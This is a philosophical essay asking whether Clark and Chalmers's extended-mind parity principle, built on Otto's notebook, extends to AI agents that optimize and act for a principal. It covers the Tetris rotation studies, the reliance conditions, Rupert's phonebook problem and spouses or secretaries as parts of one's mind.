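# Passive notebook or optimizing agent: does the extended-mind parity principle cover an AI delegate?

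## The parity principle and what an optimizing agent changes

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside a person's body can be part of that person's mind. Its best-known defence is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory, and they argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. A notebook does nothing on its own, but AI agents now plan, act, and try another way when the first fails, and people hand them work that they used to think through themselves. Does the argument for the notebook cover such an agent, or is the agent something separate that works for the person?

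Some writers already consider applying the extended-mind argument to AI. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on enhancing human intellect with AI, discusses a man called Theodore who relies on an AI adviser for moral reasoning. One worry is that his resulting moral views are not authentically his. A defender could answer that the adviser has become part of Theodore's mind, so its reasoning is his own. This answer assumes that what holds for an address in a notebook also holds for a system that reaches conclusions Theodore never reached himself.

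### Turning a shape by thought, by button and by implant

Before turning to memory, Clark and Chalmers consider a person who looks at shapes on a screen and has to say whether each would fit a socket. The person could rotate the shape in imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen faster, or, some time in the future, use a neural implant that performs the same rotation as the computer at the same speed. Using the implant looks like thinking, and the button sets off the same computation, so it is hard to say what would make pressing the button a different kind of thing. We can't settle this by pointing out that the computer is outside the skull, because whether the skull marks the boundary is the point in dispute.

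They conclude from this that a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it does something we would accept without hesitation as part of such a process if it happened in the head. Philosophers call this rule the parity principle.

The button exists in the video game Tetris, where the player presses a key to turn falling shapes and pack them into a wall. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio (1994) reported that players can turn a shape through 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds. Selecting the key adds about 200, for a total of about 300, while turning the shape mentally takes about 1,000. The mental figure is a rough estimate, with a range of 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. It comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images, and took longer the further one was turned from the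 other. The 100 milliseconds is a best case, since the average gap between keystrokes was about 250, but using the key is still faster after allowing for both caveats.

Clark and Chalmers need players to press the key in order to think, because speed alone would make it only a handy tool. Kirsh and Maglio called such a press an epistemic action, a physical act meant to make a mental task easier, as opposed to a pragmatic action, which brings the world closer to how one wants it. As evidence, they reported that players turned shapes more than placing them required. Placing a shape with four distinct orientations should take one and a half turns on average, but players made more than that, and they often started turning before they could have worked out where the shape should go.

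Later work weakens this finding. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, logged 173 games by 59 players, mostly at two tournaments, and counted moves that did not help to place the piece. Experts made almost no such moves. On the stricter counts, no player with a score over 100,000 ran a piece to the wall and back for more than 2% of pieces. Tetris is therefore a poor example of skilled people preferring to think through physical action. It can still illustrate the parity principle, which concerns what a rotation counts as when someone does use it to think. Destefano and colleagues accept that people sometimes do this. Their method probably also misses some cases, because a single rotation can both help a player recognise a shape and bring it to its final position.

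The implant is the weaker part of the argument, because what it does may not be thinking. Mikio Akagi (2009), in a master's dissertation, pointed out that a stone would not become cognitive by sitting in someone's head, so the implant needs an argument of its own. The philosopher Michael Wheeler explains in *Breaking the Waves* that if being inside the head were enough, we could turn almost any useful object into a piece of mind just by imagining it there.

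Functionalism usually fills the gap. It is the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on the role it plays, not on what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, and (if no stronger desire gets in the way) wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans, but if something made of silicon played it in a Martian or an android, the Martian or android would be in pain too. A functionalist therefore has little reason to insist that whatever plays the role must be inside the skin, so if the implant's rotation plays a role in thinking, the button's does too.

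### Equal treatment, wherever the process happens

Whether something outside the head passes the parity test depends on how closely it must match what brains do. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and old learning interferes with new. A list in a notebook shows neither effect, so a critic can say that the notebook fails the test.

Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, replies that this runs the test backwards. On his reading, one starts with the outside process exactly as it is, imagines it going on inside the head, and asks whether it would then count as cognitive. Parity therefore means equal treatment regardless of location, and does not depend on likeness to human inner processes. Clark reads his own principle the same way. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Clark calls it a "veil of metabolic ignorance", meaning that one judges the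 process without regard to whether biology carries it out.

This answers the easiest objection to counting an AI agent as part of its user's mind, which is that the agent does not work like a brain. But this does not show that the agent qualifies, because equal treatment requires a standard to apply to both brain and agent, and Clark and Wheeler disagree about where that standard should come from.

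Clark relies on common sense, our rough feeling for what counts as cognition and what counts as, say, digestion. He suspects that the mechanisms of the mind are too varied for any single theory to cover. Wheeler thinks common sense is already biased towards locating the mind in the head. If a protester stole the architect's plans for Heathrow's Terminal 5, nobody would wonder where part of the architect's mind had gone. Wheeler wants a scientific account of what makes something cognitive, one that is neutral about location. Clark replies that scientists would build such an account from studies of brains, so it would be biased towards brains.

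Wheeler has a decent counterexample to the idea that a theory about brains must be biased towards them. One classical theory explains intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by rules. Its inventors meant it as a theory of what the brain does, but a brain working on symbols written on paper might satisfy it too, with the paper as a working part. Wheeler does not claim that the theory is true. His point seems right, but it shows only that an unbiased standard is possible, and there is no agreed one yet. For now, anyone who applies the parity test to an AI agent is relying partly on intuition.

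The philosopher Mark Sprevak, whose objection Akagi discusses, argued that a standard loose enough to let Martians have minds also has absurd results. If functionalists define roles that loosely, they must accept that anyone in a library believes the contents of every book in it. Sprevak took this as a reason to reject functionalism. Akagi answers that Sprevak conflates two claims, one about thinking and one about mental states such as belief, and that someone can defend a modest version of the first without accepting the second.

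### Thinking, mind and self

There are in fact three claims to keep apart, each stronger than the one before.

Extended cognition is the claim that things outside a person can be part of their thinking. The example of the Tetris key supports at most this claim. Extended mind is the claim that things outside a person can be part of their beliefs and other mental states. Clark and Chalmers concede that the Tetris example doesn't establish extended mind, and they argue for it separately with the example of Otto's notebook.

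The extended self is the claim that things outside the body can be part of a person. Clark and Chalmers argue for this briefly at the end of their paper. They hold that a person's beliefs are part of who that person is, even when the person isn't thinking about them. If some of those beliefs are in a notebook, then so is part of the person. Anyone who rejects this conclusion, they say, has to limit the self to its current mental states.

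Clark mostly stopped distinguishing cognition from mind in later work, and Wheeler uses the two words interchangeably. But the distinction is useful for AI agents. An agent that works out a travel route could be part of how its user solves the problem without its conclusions counting as the user's beliefs. The agent would have to meet considerably stronger conditions to be part of the user.

Some critics argue that no amount of reliance on a thing makes it part of a mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) dates this dispute to the earliest responses to Clark and Chalmers. Applying the parity test to an AI agent means assuming, for the sake of argument, that enough reliance can make a thing part of a mind.

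### What "active" means

Clark and Chalmers call their position active externalism to contrast it with the views of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, who had argued that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Someone who grew up around water has thoughts about water, while a twin who grew up around a different liquid that looks the same has thoughts about that liquid, even though the two behave identically. Clark and Chalmers call the surroundings in such cases passive because they matter only as part of the thinker's history. "Active" does not refer to pursuing goals, though it is easy to misread that way in a discussion of AI.

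Clark and Chalmers call an external resource "active" when it plays a causal role in what a person is doing now. The Tetris key is active because a player who lost it would immediately do worse, just as they would after losing part of their brain. A paper notebook is also active in this sense, although it is passive in the everyday sense. An AI system that plans all day for someone who never looks at the results is not active in Clark and Chalmers's sense.

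### Inert resources, optimizers and delegates

An inert resource, such as a paper notebook or a printed map, is one whose contents change only when someone changes them.

An optimizing agent, or optimizer, chooses its actions by how well they serve an objective, and finds another way when one is blocked. If its objective is to get someone to a meeting by noon and the train is not running, it looks for a bus. Many things are neither inert nor optimizers. The Tetris key, unlike a notebook, produces a new image, but it has no objective and tries nothing else if the rotation fails.

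Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "agency" more broadly, for the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A system could have that capacity while working through a fixed list of steps. An optimizer has an objective as well, which goes on selecting its actions when the list runs out. (Whether a given system really has one is a further question, with formal tests of its own.)

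A delegate is an optimizing agent authorised to act for someone, its principal. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing AI agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent turns the user's intentions into actions within the permissions the user has granted and the constraints the designer enforces. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent delegated while somebody has the authority to revoke or override its goals, and autonomous when nobody does, regardless of where the goals came from. By this definition, a so-called autonomous car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

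"Principal" is narrower than "user". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. If a chatbot passes a medical question on to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user, but the principal is still the person who wanted the answer.

### Five differences between a notebook and a delegate

An AI delegate differs from Otto's notebook in several ways, and any of them might make the parity argument fail. A system can also have one of these features without the others. For example, it can produce new text without acting on anything. So it helps to change one feature at a time.

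1. Whether the resource is itself a thinker. People remember things for each other, and a person already has a mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* separates the question whether a resource understands anything from the question what role it plays in the user's thinking. The parity principle is about role. Still, it is natural to suspect that something with a mind of its own cannot be a piece of somebody else's.
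2. Whose goals shape it. Otto writes his own notebook. An agent of the kind that *ADEPTS* describes answers to its designer's constraints as well as its user's permissions, so at least two parties have a hand in what it does.
3. Whether it generates. A notebook gives back what someone put in. Theodore's adviser gives him conclusions that nobody wrote down beforehand.
4. Whether it acts unattended. The Tetris key does nothing until the player presses it, and the player sees the result straight away. A delegate may finish a job before its principal has thought about it.
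5. Whether it holds an objective. This is what makes something an optimizer, and it gives rise to the objection that a delegate is a second agent and for that reason no part of its principal.

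## Otto's notebook: a record that does nothing by itself

To get from thinking to belief, Clark and Chalmers compare two people on their way to the same museum.

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto carries his notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

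Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook. They rely on a distinction between occurrent beliefs, which a person is consciously considering, and standing (or dispositional) beliefs, which a person has without thinking about them. Nearly everything anyone believes at a given moment is a standing belief. Their argument goes roughly like this:

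1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind.
2. What made this a belief was its role. The information was there when she needed it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains why she walked where she did.
3. The entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. As with the Tetris key, being outside the head can't by itself make the difference.
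5. So Otto also believed it, before he looked.

One could reject step 1 and count only occurrent beliefs as real. Clark and Chalmers concede that this may be the most consistent way to resist their argument, but it would also mean that Inga has almost no beliefs.

Most critics challenge step 3 by pointing to a difference between the notebook and memory. Clark and Chalmers usually reply with a case in which someone's internal memory has the same feature. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't use the notebook in the shower, but Inga can't use her beliefs while she sleeps, and she still has them. If the objection is that Otto's link to the page is slow, their imaginary Lucy has a slow link to her memory and still believes what she can easily retrieve. Otto has to read the notebook with his eyes, but the Terminator, in the film, also sees his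 memories displayed in front of him.

Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. If the entries are beliefs, the two men differ in what they believe although nothing inside them differs. This follows from the argument but gives it no independent support, because someone who rejects step 3 can say that both men believe the same thing, that the museum is at whatever address is in the notebook.

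### The Otto two-step

In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark says the most common response is still what he calls the Otto two-step. According to this response, Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook. That belief leads him to look, and by looking he acquires a new belief about the street.

Clark replies by asking why nobody describes Inga this way. Saying that she believed her memory held the address, consulted it, and so came to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street would add a step that explains nothing. It would probably also be psychologically false, since Inga just uses her memory without any beliefs about it. Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way. If we mention the notebook to explain this walk, we must mention it to explain almost everything else he does, and Clark and Chalmers call that "one step too many".

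The philosopher Keith Butler objected, though, that Inga does not have to look at anything. Clark replies that if Otto and the notebook form a single system, then information passing between them is no more perception than Inga's recall is. But he admits that each side risks assuming its own conclusion, so the argument rests mostly on simplicity. The strength of that argument depends on what needs explaining. We can explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street without mentioning the notebook, but we need it to explain why he stopped under a street lamp on the way, because he needed light to read it.

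### The reliance conditions

Not everything a person looks up is a belief, so Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case a clear one. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant. The notebook is easily accessible. He automatically endorses what he finds in it. And he consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

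Clark and Chalmers doubt the last condition, prior endorsement, because people may pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. Clark leaves it out when he restates the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, and he thinks the remaining three give sensible results. A book in his home library fails them, and so does Google on a phone, because people don't accept what they find there as readily as a clear memory.

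In a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, a long-standing critic of Clark and Chalmers, read the conditions as a test that a resource passes or fails. He imagined Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always right. If automatic endorsement were necessary, Dotto would have no memory for names, which seems wrong. Daniel Weiskopf, another critic, suggested in the comments that Dotto remembers the names but does not believe them. That seems right, and it means that the conditions concern belief, not memory in general.

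Chalmers replied in the same thread that he and Clark had never meant to give necessary conditions, or even strictly sufficient ones. They had picked out features that make Otto's case clear, and the fewer of these a similar case has, the less clearly it involves belief. So if an AI system meets only some of the conditions, there may be no definite answer about whether its case involves belief. Chalmers also said that by "endorse" they roughly meant "occurrently believe".

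### Sterile text

According to Clark, the philosopher Terry Dartnall objected privately that the comparison rests on an outdated picture of memory as a store of sentences to be retrieved. Biological memory is active, he argued, whereas a notebook contains "sterile text", which he thought could not support cognition. Someone with a chip in their head containing a treatise on nuclear physics would not know nuclear physics as a result, and the treatise might even be in a language they can't read.

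Dartnall (2005), in *Does the World Leak Into the Mind?*, uses an example for a different purpose that helps to show how a mind can discover something new from what it already holds. You look at a half-finished jigsaw puzzle, leave the room, turn one of the pieces in your imagination and discover where it fits. You did not know this while you were in the room, so you can't simply be remembering it. A sketch of the puzzle in Otto's notebook would yield nothing new until Otto turned the piece himself.

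Clark accepts that memory is active. Recall is partly reconstruction, which a person's mood, goals and later experiences influence, and he allows that the line between remembering and reasoning may be blurred. He claims that the notebook does cognitive work as part of a larger system that includes Otto, not that it could think alone, any more than a single neuron can. To test this, he imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them back later. The images do nothing while in storage, yet we would surely count them as part of the Martians' minds. Cognitive scientists also spent years thinking of human memory as something like stored text, and nobody concluded that humans would have no minds if this were true.

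For Clark, what matters is how people use information once they retrieve it. An experimenter might distort Inga's memory of the colour of a car in an accident, while a note Otto made at the time would not change. Inga and Otto would then give different answers, but each would base their answer and further beliefs on what they retrieved. Clark and Chalmers require only that the person typically trusts the information and that it guides reasoning, choice and behaviour in more or less the usual way.

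This seems a good answer to the charge of inactivity, but the chip example also raises an objection about understanding, which Clark handles less well. He points out that people can learn a Latin text by heart without understanding it, and that we count this as a kind of knowledge. It is, but they know which words come next, not what the text is about. The same would be true of the person with the chip. Otto doesn't have this problem, because he wrote his entries himself and so understands them.

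Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, revives the objection about activity, and unlike many critics she accepts functionalism. She argues that memory's errors come from the same processes that make it useful. She draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store both the exact details of an event and its gist. The details fade quickly. The gist lasts longer and helps people generalise, but it also leads them to remember related things that never happened. Memories also vary in confidence, whereas every line in Otto's notebook has the same standing, whether it concerns the museum or a lunch five years ago. To match memory, an entry would have to gain or lose authority as circumstances changed, and consulting it would have to be able to change it.

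Popple may well be right that the notebook is not a memory in this sense, but the entry could still be a belief. If Inga had an unusual brain that recorded addresses exactly and never revised them, she would still believe that the museum was on 53rd Street. An AI system that reweighs and rewrites its records as it retrieves them also comes closer to meeting Popple's standard than paper does, so her objection to the notebook is not an objection to active resources.

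If Clark's reply works, a resource can be part of a mind without being active. The reply leaves open whether an active resource can be part of one too. Biological memory shows that part of a mind can be active in some ways, since memory constantly reorganises itself and nobody thinks it belongs to someone else. But reorganising information is different from what an optimizer does, and Dartnall and Clark were not arguing about optimizers.

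### What the argument gets from inertness

None of the reliance conditions requires a resource to be inert. An AI system could be in constant use, easily accessible and automatically trusted. But several other things are true of Otto because his notebook is inert, and they make the argument easier to accept.

Otto gets nothing from the notebook unless he opens it. He already wants to see the exhibition when he looks up the address, so the notebook supplies a belief but not the desire. If a phone notified him of the exhibition at breakfast and included directions, it would be part of the reason he went at all. That alone can't disqualify the phone, since memories also come to mind unasked, and equal treatment means allowing the phone the same. But it raises a question that the notebook doesn't, about what determines which things come up.

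Otto also decides what to do with an entry. Beliefs alone don't settle what anyone does. Otto uses the museum's address to get there, but he could use it to stay away if he owed money to somebody who worked there. Clark rejects the view that only what makes the final decision belongs to the mind, so the notebook can be part of Otto's mind even though it decides nothing. A system that finds the address and orders a taxi, however, does more than a stored belief does. The comparison with Inga's memory covers finding the address, but ordering the taxi needs a separate argument.

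Inertness also helps with the two-step explanation. The notebook can drop out of explanations of what Otto does because it always contributes in the same way, by giving back what he put in. Strictly, the reply needs only steadiness, since Inga's memory is not inert and we still leave it out unless it goes wrong. An inert record is automatically steady, at least while nobody interferes with it. We would have to check whether an active system was steady, and if its behaviour varied in ways that changed what Otto did, mentioning it would no longer be one step too many.

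### The phonebook problem

The entries are also Otto's own, and this turns out to be harder to do without than Clark and Chalmers would like.

Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, asks what follows if the prior endorsement condition is dropped. In his example, Otto has a telephone and can call directory assistance. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and Otto accepts the numbers he is given without question. By the other three conditions, Otto already has a belief about what each listed person's number is. Rupert finds this absurd, and philosophers now call the general problem cognitive bloat.

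Clark and Chalmers partly answer this by treating a readiness to say "I don't know" as a sign that the information is not yet a belief. Most people asked for a stranger's number say "I don't know, but I can find out", whereas Otto won't say that he doesn't know until he has checked his notebook. But this test makes belief depend on habit. Someone who got used to calling the operator before admitting ignorance would count as having a belief about every number in the city that the operator could give.

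Requiring prior endorsement again would remove the unwanted beliefs, since Otto has never considered most of the numbers. Rupert argues that Clark and Chalmers can't comfortably do this. Ordinary beliefs don't need prior endorsement, as Clark and Chalmers themselves suspect, so requiring it would hold the notebook to a stricter standard than the brain. It would also give a special role to a conscious act inside Otto's head, which fits better with embedded cognition, a rival view on which thinking depends heavily on outside aids that are not part of it.

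Rupert considers two substitutes for prior endorsement. Clark suggested elsewhere that the resource must be tailored to the person. Rupert objects that if Otto were a king and ordered his subjects to compile a directory for his personal use, he would still not believe everything in it. William Lycan suggested, without endorsing the extended view, that the person must have caused the entries to exist. Rupert replies that a person can create an enormous database with a single keystroke. The person would at least have to understand the entries, which brings back something very like prior endorsement.

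Rupert's keystroke example, which he offered as a passing counterexample, describes fairly well what happens when someone asks an AI system to research a subject and keep notes. Such a system makes the phonebook problem worse, because it can meet the conditions other than prior endorsement better than any directory. Its notes concern the user's own affairs, so the user has reason to consult them all day and may come to trust them as Otto trusts his notebook. Yet the user may have read almost none of them. Requiring prior endorsement means the unread notes are not beliefs, however much the user relies on the system, while dropping the requirement means the user gains new beliefs whenever the system adds notes overnight.

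If the system composes an answer only when someone asks, it is also unclear what the user is supposed to have believed beforehand. The claim about Otto was that he believed the address before he looked it up. The phone numbers at least existed before he called, whereas here there is no entry until the user asks.

Chalmers's comments on Aizawa's post suggest that some of what a system infers from Otto's entries could still count as his beliefs. Aizawa raised the belief that kangaroos can't fly, which most people hold without ever having thought about it. Chalmers agreed that it is a standing belief, and said that it counts as one partly because it follows from other things they believe. So if Otto's own entries put both his hotel and the museum on 53rd Street, a system that told him they were on the same street would arguably be reporting something he already believed. This works only for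 short and obvious steps. People who accept a set of axioms don't already believe every theorem that follows from them, and AI systems are worth consulting mostly for conclusions that, like many theorems, aren't obvious.

Another option is to attribute the additional beliefs to a hybrid agent made up of the person and the resource, so that Otto himself does not believe the phone numbers. That avoids the absurdity but gives up the claim that the notebook extends Otto's own mind.

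## A spouse, a secretary and a waiter: other people as part of one's mind

Near the end of their paper, Clark and Chalmers ask whether the states of other thinkers could partly make up one's own mental states, and they see no reason why not, in principle. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, even though a partner, unlike a notebook, has aims of their own.

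"The Extended Mind" gives a real example in a footnote, from a 1995 *New York Times* article about John Wooden, the former UCLA basketball coach. Wooden and his wife Nell went to 36 consecutive Final Fours, the last rounds of the American college championship. He rarely remembered names, so Nell, who rarely forgot one, recognised people for him in the packed lobbies.

Other people might play a narrower role. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his own favourite meals, and Clark and Chalmers suggest that this could even be a case of extended desire. A secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might also hold some of a person's beliefs. This depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, which a relationship can have in one area of life but not in others.

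Clark and Chalmers suggested these cases but didn't work them out. Ongaro, Hardman and Deschenaux (2022), in *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central*, point out that the waiter was only mentioned. The waiter is also a weak example, because a regular customer usually knows what he likes. For the waiter to do the notebook's job, the customer would have to ask what he enjoys there and accept the answer.

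Clark was more cautious in *Memento's Revenge*. He gives other people's opinions as his example of something we don't automatically endorse, and concludes that other people typically don't qualify as part of one's mind, but could in rare cases. The couple in the original paper was already unusual, so his position changed less than it seems.

### Olaf and his wife

Tollefsen (2006), in *From extended mind to collective mind*, describes such a couple in detail. Olaf has been married for 30 years. He doesn't have Alzheimer's disease, but he gets lost in his work and has trouble remembering appointments, phone numbers and addresses. His wife is always with him and supplies whatever he needs to get through the day. (Tollefsen calls her Inga, but she is not the Inga who walks to the museum.)

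The blog post *You and your significant other* (2015) quotes Tollefsen's argument that Olaf's wife meets all the reliance conditions. Olaf regularly asks her when he is meeting the dean, or for his teaching assistant's name. He accepts her answers automatically and trusts them more than his own memory, so when he thinks he has an appointment on Thursday, he asks her to confirm it. She is easy to reach because she is always there. Olaf also endorsed the information earlier, for instance when he asked her to remind him of an appointment at four.

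This last condition limits the example and so avoids the phonebook problem. What Olaf's wife knows counts among his beliefs only if he once accepted it and left it with her.

Tollefsen also thinks that Olaf's wife is more reliable than a notebook because she is active. Otto might leave his notebook at home or put it through the wash, whereas a loving and committed partner stays through illness and memory loss. This suggests that an active resource can sometimes meet the conditions better than an inert one. But Olaf's access to his own appointments now depends on his wife's continuing to love him, a risk he wouldn't face with a notebook.

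Some evidence suggests that couples share the work of remembering. The same blog post describes an experiment by Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) with 118 people who had been in close relationships for at least three months. Real couples remembered more than pairs put together in the laboratory, as long as nobody told them how to organise the task. When the researchers imposed a plan, the couples did worse than the improvised pairs, probably because they already had an unspoken arrangement and the plan got in its way. Wegner and colleagues called such an arrangement transactive memory. Each partner learns roughly what the other knows in detail, so both can use it.

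This supports the claim that partners rely on each other, but it is slightly awkward for the claim about belief. Clark's answer to the Otto two-step was that people use their memory without any beliefs about what it contains. Someone with a transactive memory does seem to have such beliefs about their partner ("she'll know his name"), which is the first of the two steps. A defender could say that the arrangement is mostly implicit, and the trouble the imposed plan caused fits that. Harris and colleagues (2014), whom the blog post also discusses, found mixed results among intimate couples and concluded that people don't universally develop or use transactive memory systems.

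Tollefsen's own interest is in groups. Many philosophers deny that a group can literally believe anything, partly because they think that mental states are in minds and minds are in heads, and a group has no head. If some of Olaf's beliefs are outside his head, this reason fails. She concludes that people occasionally form collective systems that support belief. But removing one objection to collective minds doesn't show that Olaf and his wife have one. Everything she stores for him concerns his day, and he is the one who acts on it, so the simpler description is that the beliefs are Olaf's. (A ship's crew is a better candidate for a mind that belongs to the group.)

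### Gallagher's version without the parity principle

*The socially extended mind* (Gallagher, 2013) gives a different argument for counting other people as part of one's mind. Gallagher thinks the parity principle and the reliance conditions both start from a mistaken picture of the mind as a collection of beliefs, desires and stored information. His view, a form of enactivism, is that thinking is an activity, such as solving a problem or reaching a judgment, that a person carries out by engaging with their surroundings. What the surroundings contribute counts as part of the thinking if the person interacts with it in the right way, even if it has no counterpart in the head.

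Gallagher's main example is the law. Alexis has to judge whether a claim is legitimate. In one version she weighs the evidence by her own sense of fairness. In another, experts decide which questions she can consider, and in a third they also give her possible answers and rules for deciding. Other people do more of the work in each version, although even in the first someone has already chosen her task and her evidence. Gallagher holds that the legal system does some of Alexis's cognitive work. He calls it a mental institution, meaning that certain kinds of thinking happen through it and could not exist without it.

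A critic will say that the law only influences what Alexis thinks. Gallagher agrees that many things merely influence a judgment, and cites a study by Danziger and colleagues (2011) in which judges' rate of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost none over a session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Whatever the true size of that effect, a ruling is a legal ruling because of the rules of evidence, not hunger, and Gallagher concludes that those rules are part of the judgment.

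In *From Notebooks to Institutions*, Slors (2020) thinks this gets the relation between part and whole the wrong way round. Suppose a company's board is split five to five on a reorganisation and the last member raises her hand. The gesture is a vote only because the board has rules about voting. That makes her gesture part of the institution, but it doesn't make the institution part of her thinking, as the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto's. If the institution were part of her thinking, her mind would have no clear limits, because an institution consists of many people, each of whom depends on further people in the same way.

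Gallagher answers the worry about limits by arguing that an institution is part of someone's thinking only while that person is working with it. This restricts when Alexis's mind extends into the legal system, but not how far. Slors's description is better because it keeps Gallagher's observation that some thoughts are impossible without other people, but doesn't require those people to be part of anyone's mind.

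Ongaro and colleagues object instead that Alexis is still using other people to solve a problem of her own. They think the mind extends to others mainly when people share a task. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which one group of people in a park runs to a shelter because of rain, and another makes the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers act on a shared intention, which Ongaro and colleagues say each dancer has individually, so it involves no group mind. If Olaf and his wife both mean to get him to the dean's office on time, she is more like a fellow dancer than a notebook. But a dancer contributes to the ballet by having the shared aim herself, and nobody would describe her as part of the dancer next to her.

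### Taking someone's word for it

When Olaf's wife tells him the time of a meeting, he takes her word for it, but remembering the time himself wouldn't involve taking anyone's word. Speakers have reasons for speaking, sometimes including reasons to lie, so listeners usually keep some guard up. One could therefore object that Olaf's wife gives him testimony, which is too different from memory for the comparison with Otto to work.

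The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a general version of this worry against the notebook. He argued that other people can tamper with information outside the body, so we check what we perceive in ways that we don't check what we remember. Clark replies that we should look at how guarded a person actually is. The less Otto guards against deception, the more his use of the notebook resembles remembering, and if he became suspicious and started double-checking, the notebook would stop counting as part of his mind. Olaf easily meets this standard, since he doesn't check what his wife tells him even against his own memory.

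Gallagher would drop the requirement that Otto accept his notebook's entries without reflection. If using the notebook this way counts as thinking, then reflecting on an entry before accepting it adds more thinking. It would be strange if that stopped his use of the notebook from counting as thinking.

That is a good argument about thinking, but it doesn't work for belief. If Olaf has to decide whether to accept his wife's answer, he didn't already believe it when he asked. A more sceptical husband could still work things out with his wife, perhaps very well, but she would not be storing his beliefs.

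Another question is whether Olaf is entitled to trust his wife. Carter and Kallestrup, whose proposal Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* discusses, would also require the person to have endorsed the resource's reliability in a way that is itself reliable and not circular. Otto can't use the notebook to establish that the notebook is reliable. Olaf has a similar problem, because he lets his wife overrule the memory he might have used to check what she says. But he can turn up on Thursday and see whether the dean is there, just as Otto can go to 53rd Street and see whether the museum is there. The condition may be hard to meet, but it is about equally hard for a notebook and a wife.

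The objection from testimony therefore excludes most people, as Clark said it would, but it doesn't exclude Olaf's wife.

### When the other person refuses

Suppose Olaf once gave his wife an old friend's phone number to remember. She dislikes the friend, and when Olaf asks for the number, she says she has forgotten it.

Clark and Chalmers can say that the mere possibility of Olaf's wife refusing is harmless, as they did about the theft of Otto's notebook. They require only that the information be available in most of the situations where he needs it, and it is if she hardly ever refuses.

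If Olaf's wife actually refuses to tell him the number, she still remembers it, but it no longer guides anything he does. On Clark and Chalmers's account, he has apparently lost a belief because his wife came to dislike his friend, and he will get it back if she relents.

Ordinary memory can also hold something that a person can't retrieve, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue, so blocked access alone doesn't distinguish a wife from a memory. The difference is in why access is blocked. To explain why Olaf didn't ring his friend, we mainly need to know his wife's reasons. On days when she cooperates, we can leave her out of explanations of what he does, just as we could leave out Otto's notebook because it was steady.

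Slors offers a partial reply. He argues that shared norms make people in an institution predictable, and that this predictability plays the role that reliable availability and automatic endorsement play for the notebook. He has legal systems and company boards in mind, but the idea applies equally well to a secretary. Her job is to keep track of appointments, and she fails at it if she hides one, so a good secretary may well be more dependable than a notebook.

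The reply does explain why the secretary is dependable. But nobody needs to oblige their own memory to work. We place obligations on someone who could act otherwise and might have a reason to, so explaining the secretary's dependability by norms already treats her as a separate agent.

Advice causes the opposite problem, because Olaf gets more than he stored. His wife tells him that the meeting is at four and that he should cancel it. He left the time with her, but the suggestion to cancel is her opinion. Yet if Olaf always follows her advice without question, it is constantly available, easy to get and automatically accepted, just like the appointment.

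Clark and Chalmers come close to accepting this kind of case in a footnote about doctors. They build on Tyler Burge's example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis affects only the joints. If the patient always defers to his doctor when he acts on his condition, they say, then perhaps he has something like the true belief that he has some other disease there. This is hard to accept, because the patient would tell anyone who asked that he had arthritis. It seems more accurate to say that he is ready to believe whatever the doctor tells him. Requiring prior endorsement gives the natural result in both cases, since it counts the appointment as a belief but not the advice or the diagnosis. But it also brings back Rupert's complaint about a double standard.

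### The wife or what she remembers

If Olaf's mind does extend to his wife, it could include her or only some of what she remembers. Clark and Chalmers's wording favours the second answer. They ask about the *states* of other thinkers, and in their interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs, rather than the partner, play the role of the notebook.

We can test this by replacing Olaf's wife with a device that stores what he tells it and gives the same answers when he asks. If Olaf believed before the replacement that the meeting was at four, he would still believe it afterward. So her affection and her plans weren't what made this his belief. As Tollefsen pointed out, they helped keep the information available, but Otto's coat pocket does that for the notebook, and nobody thinks the pocket is part of his belief about the museum.

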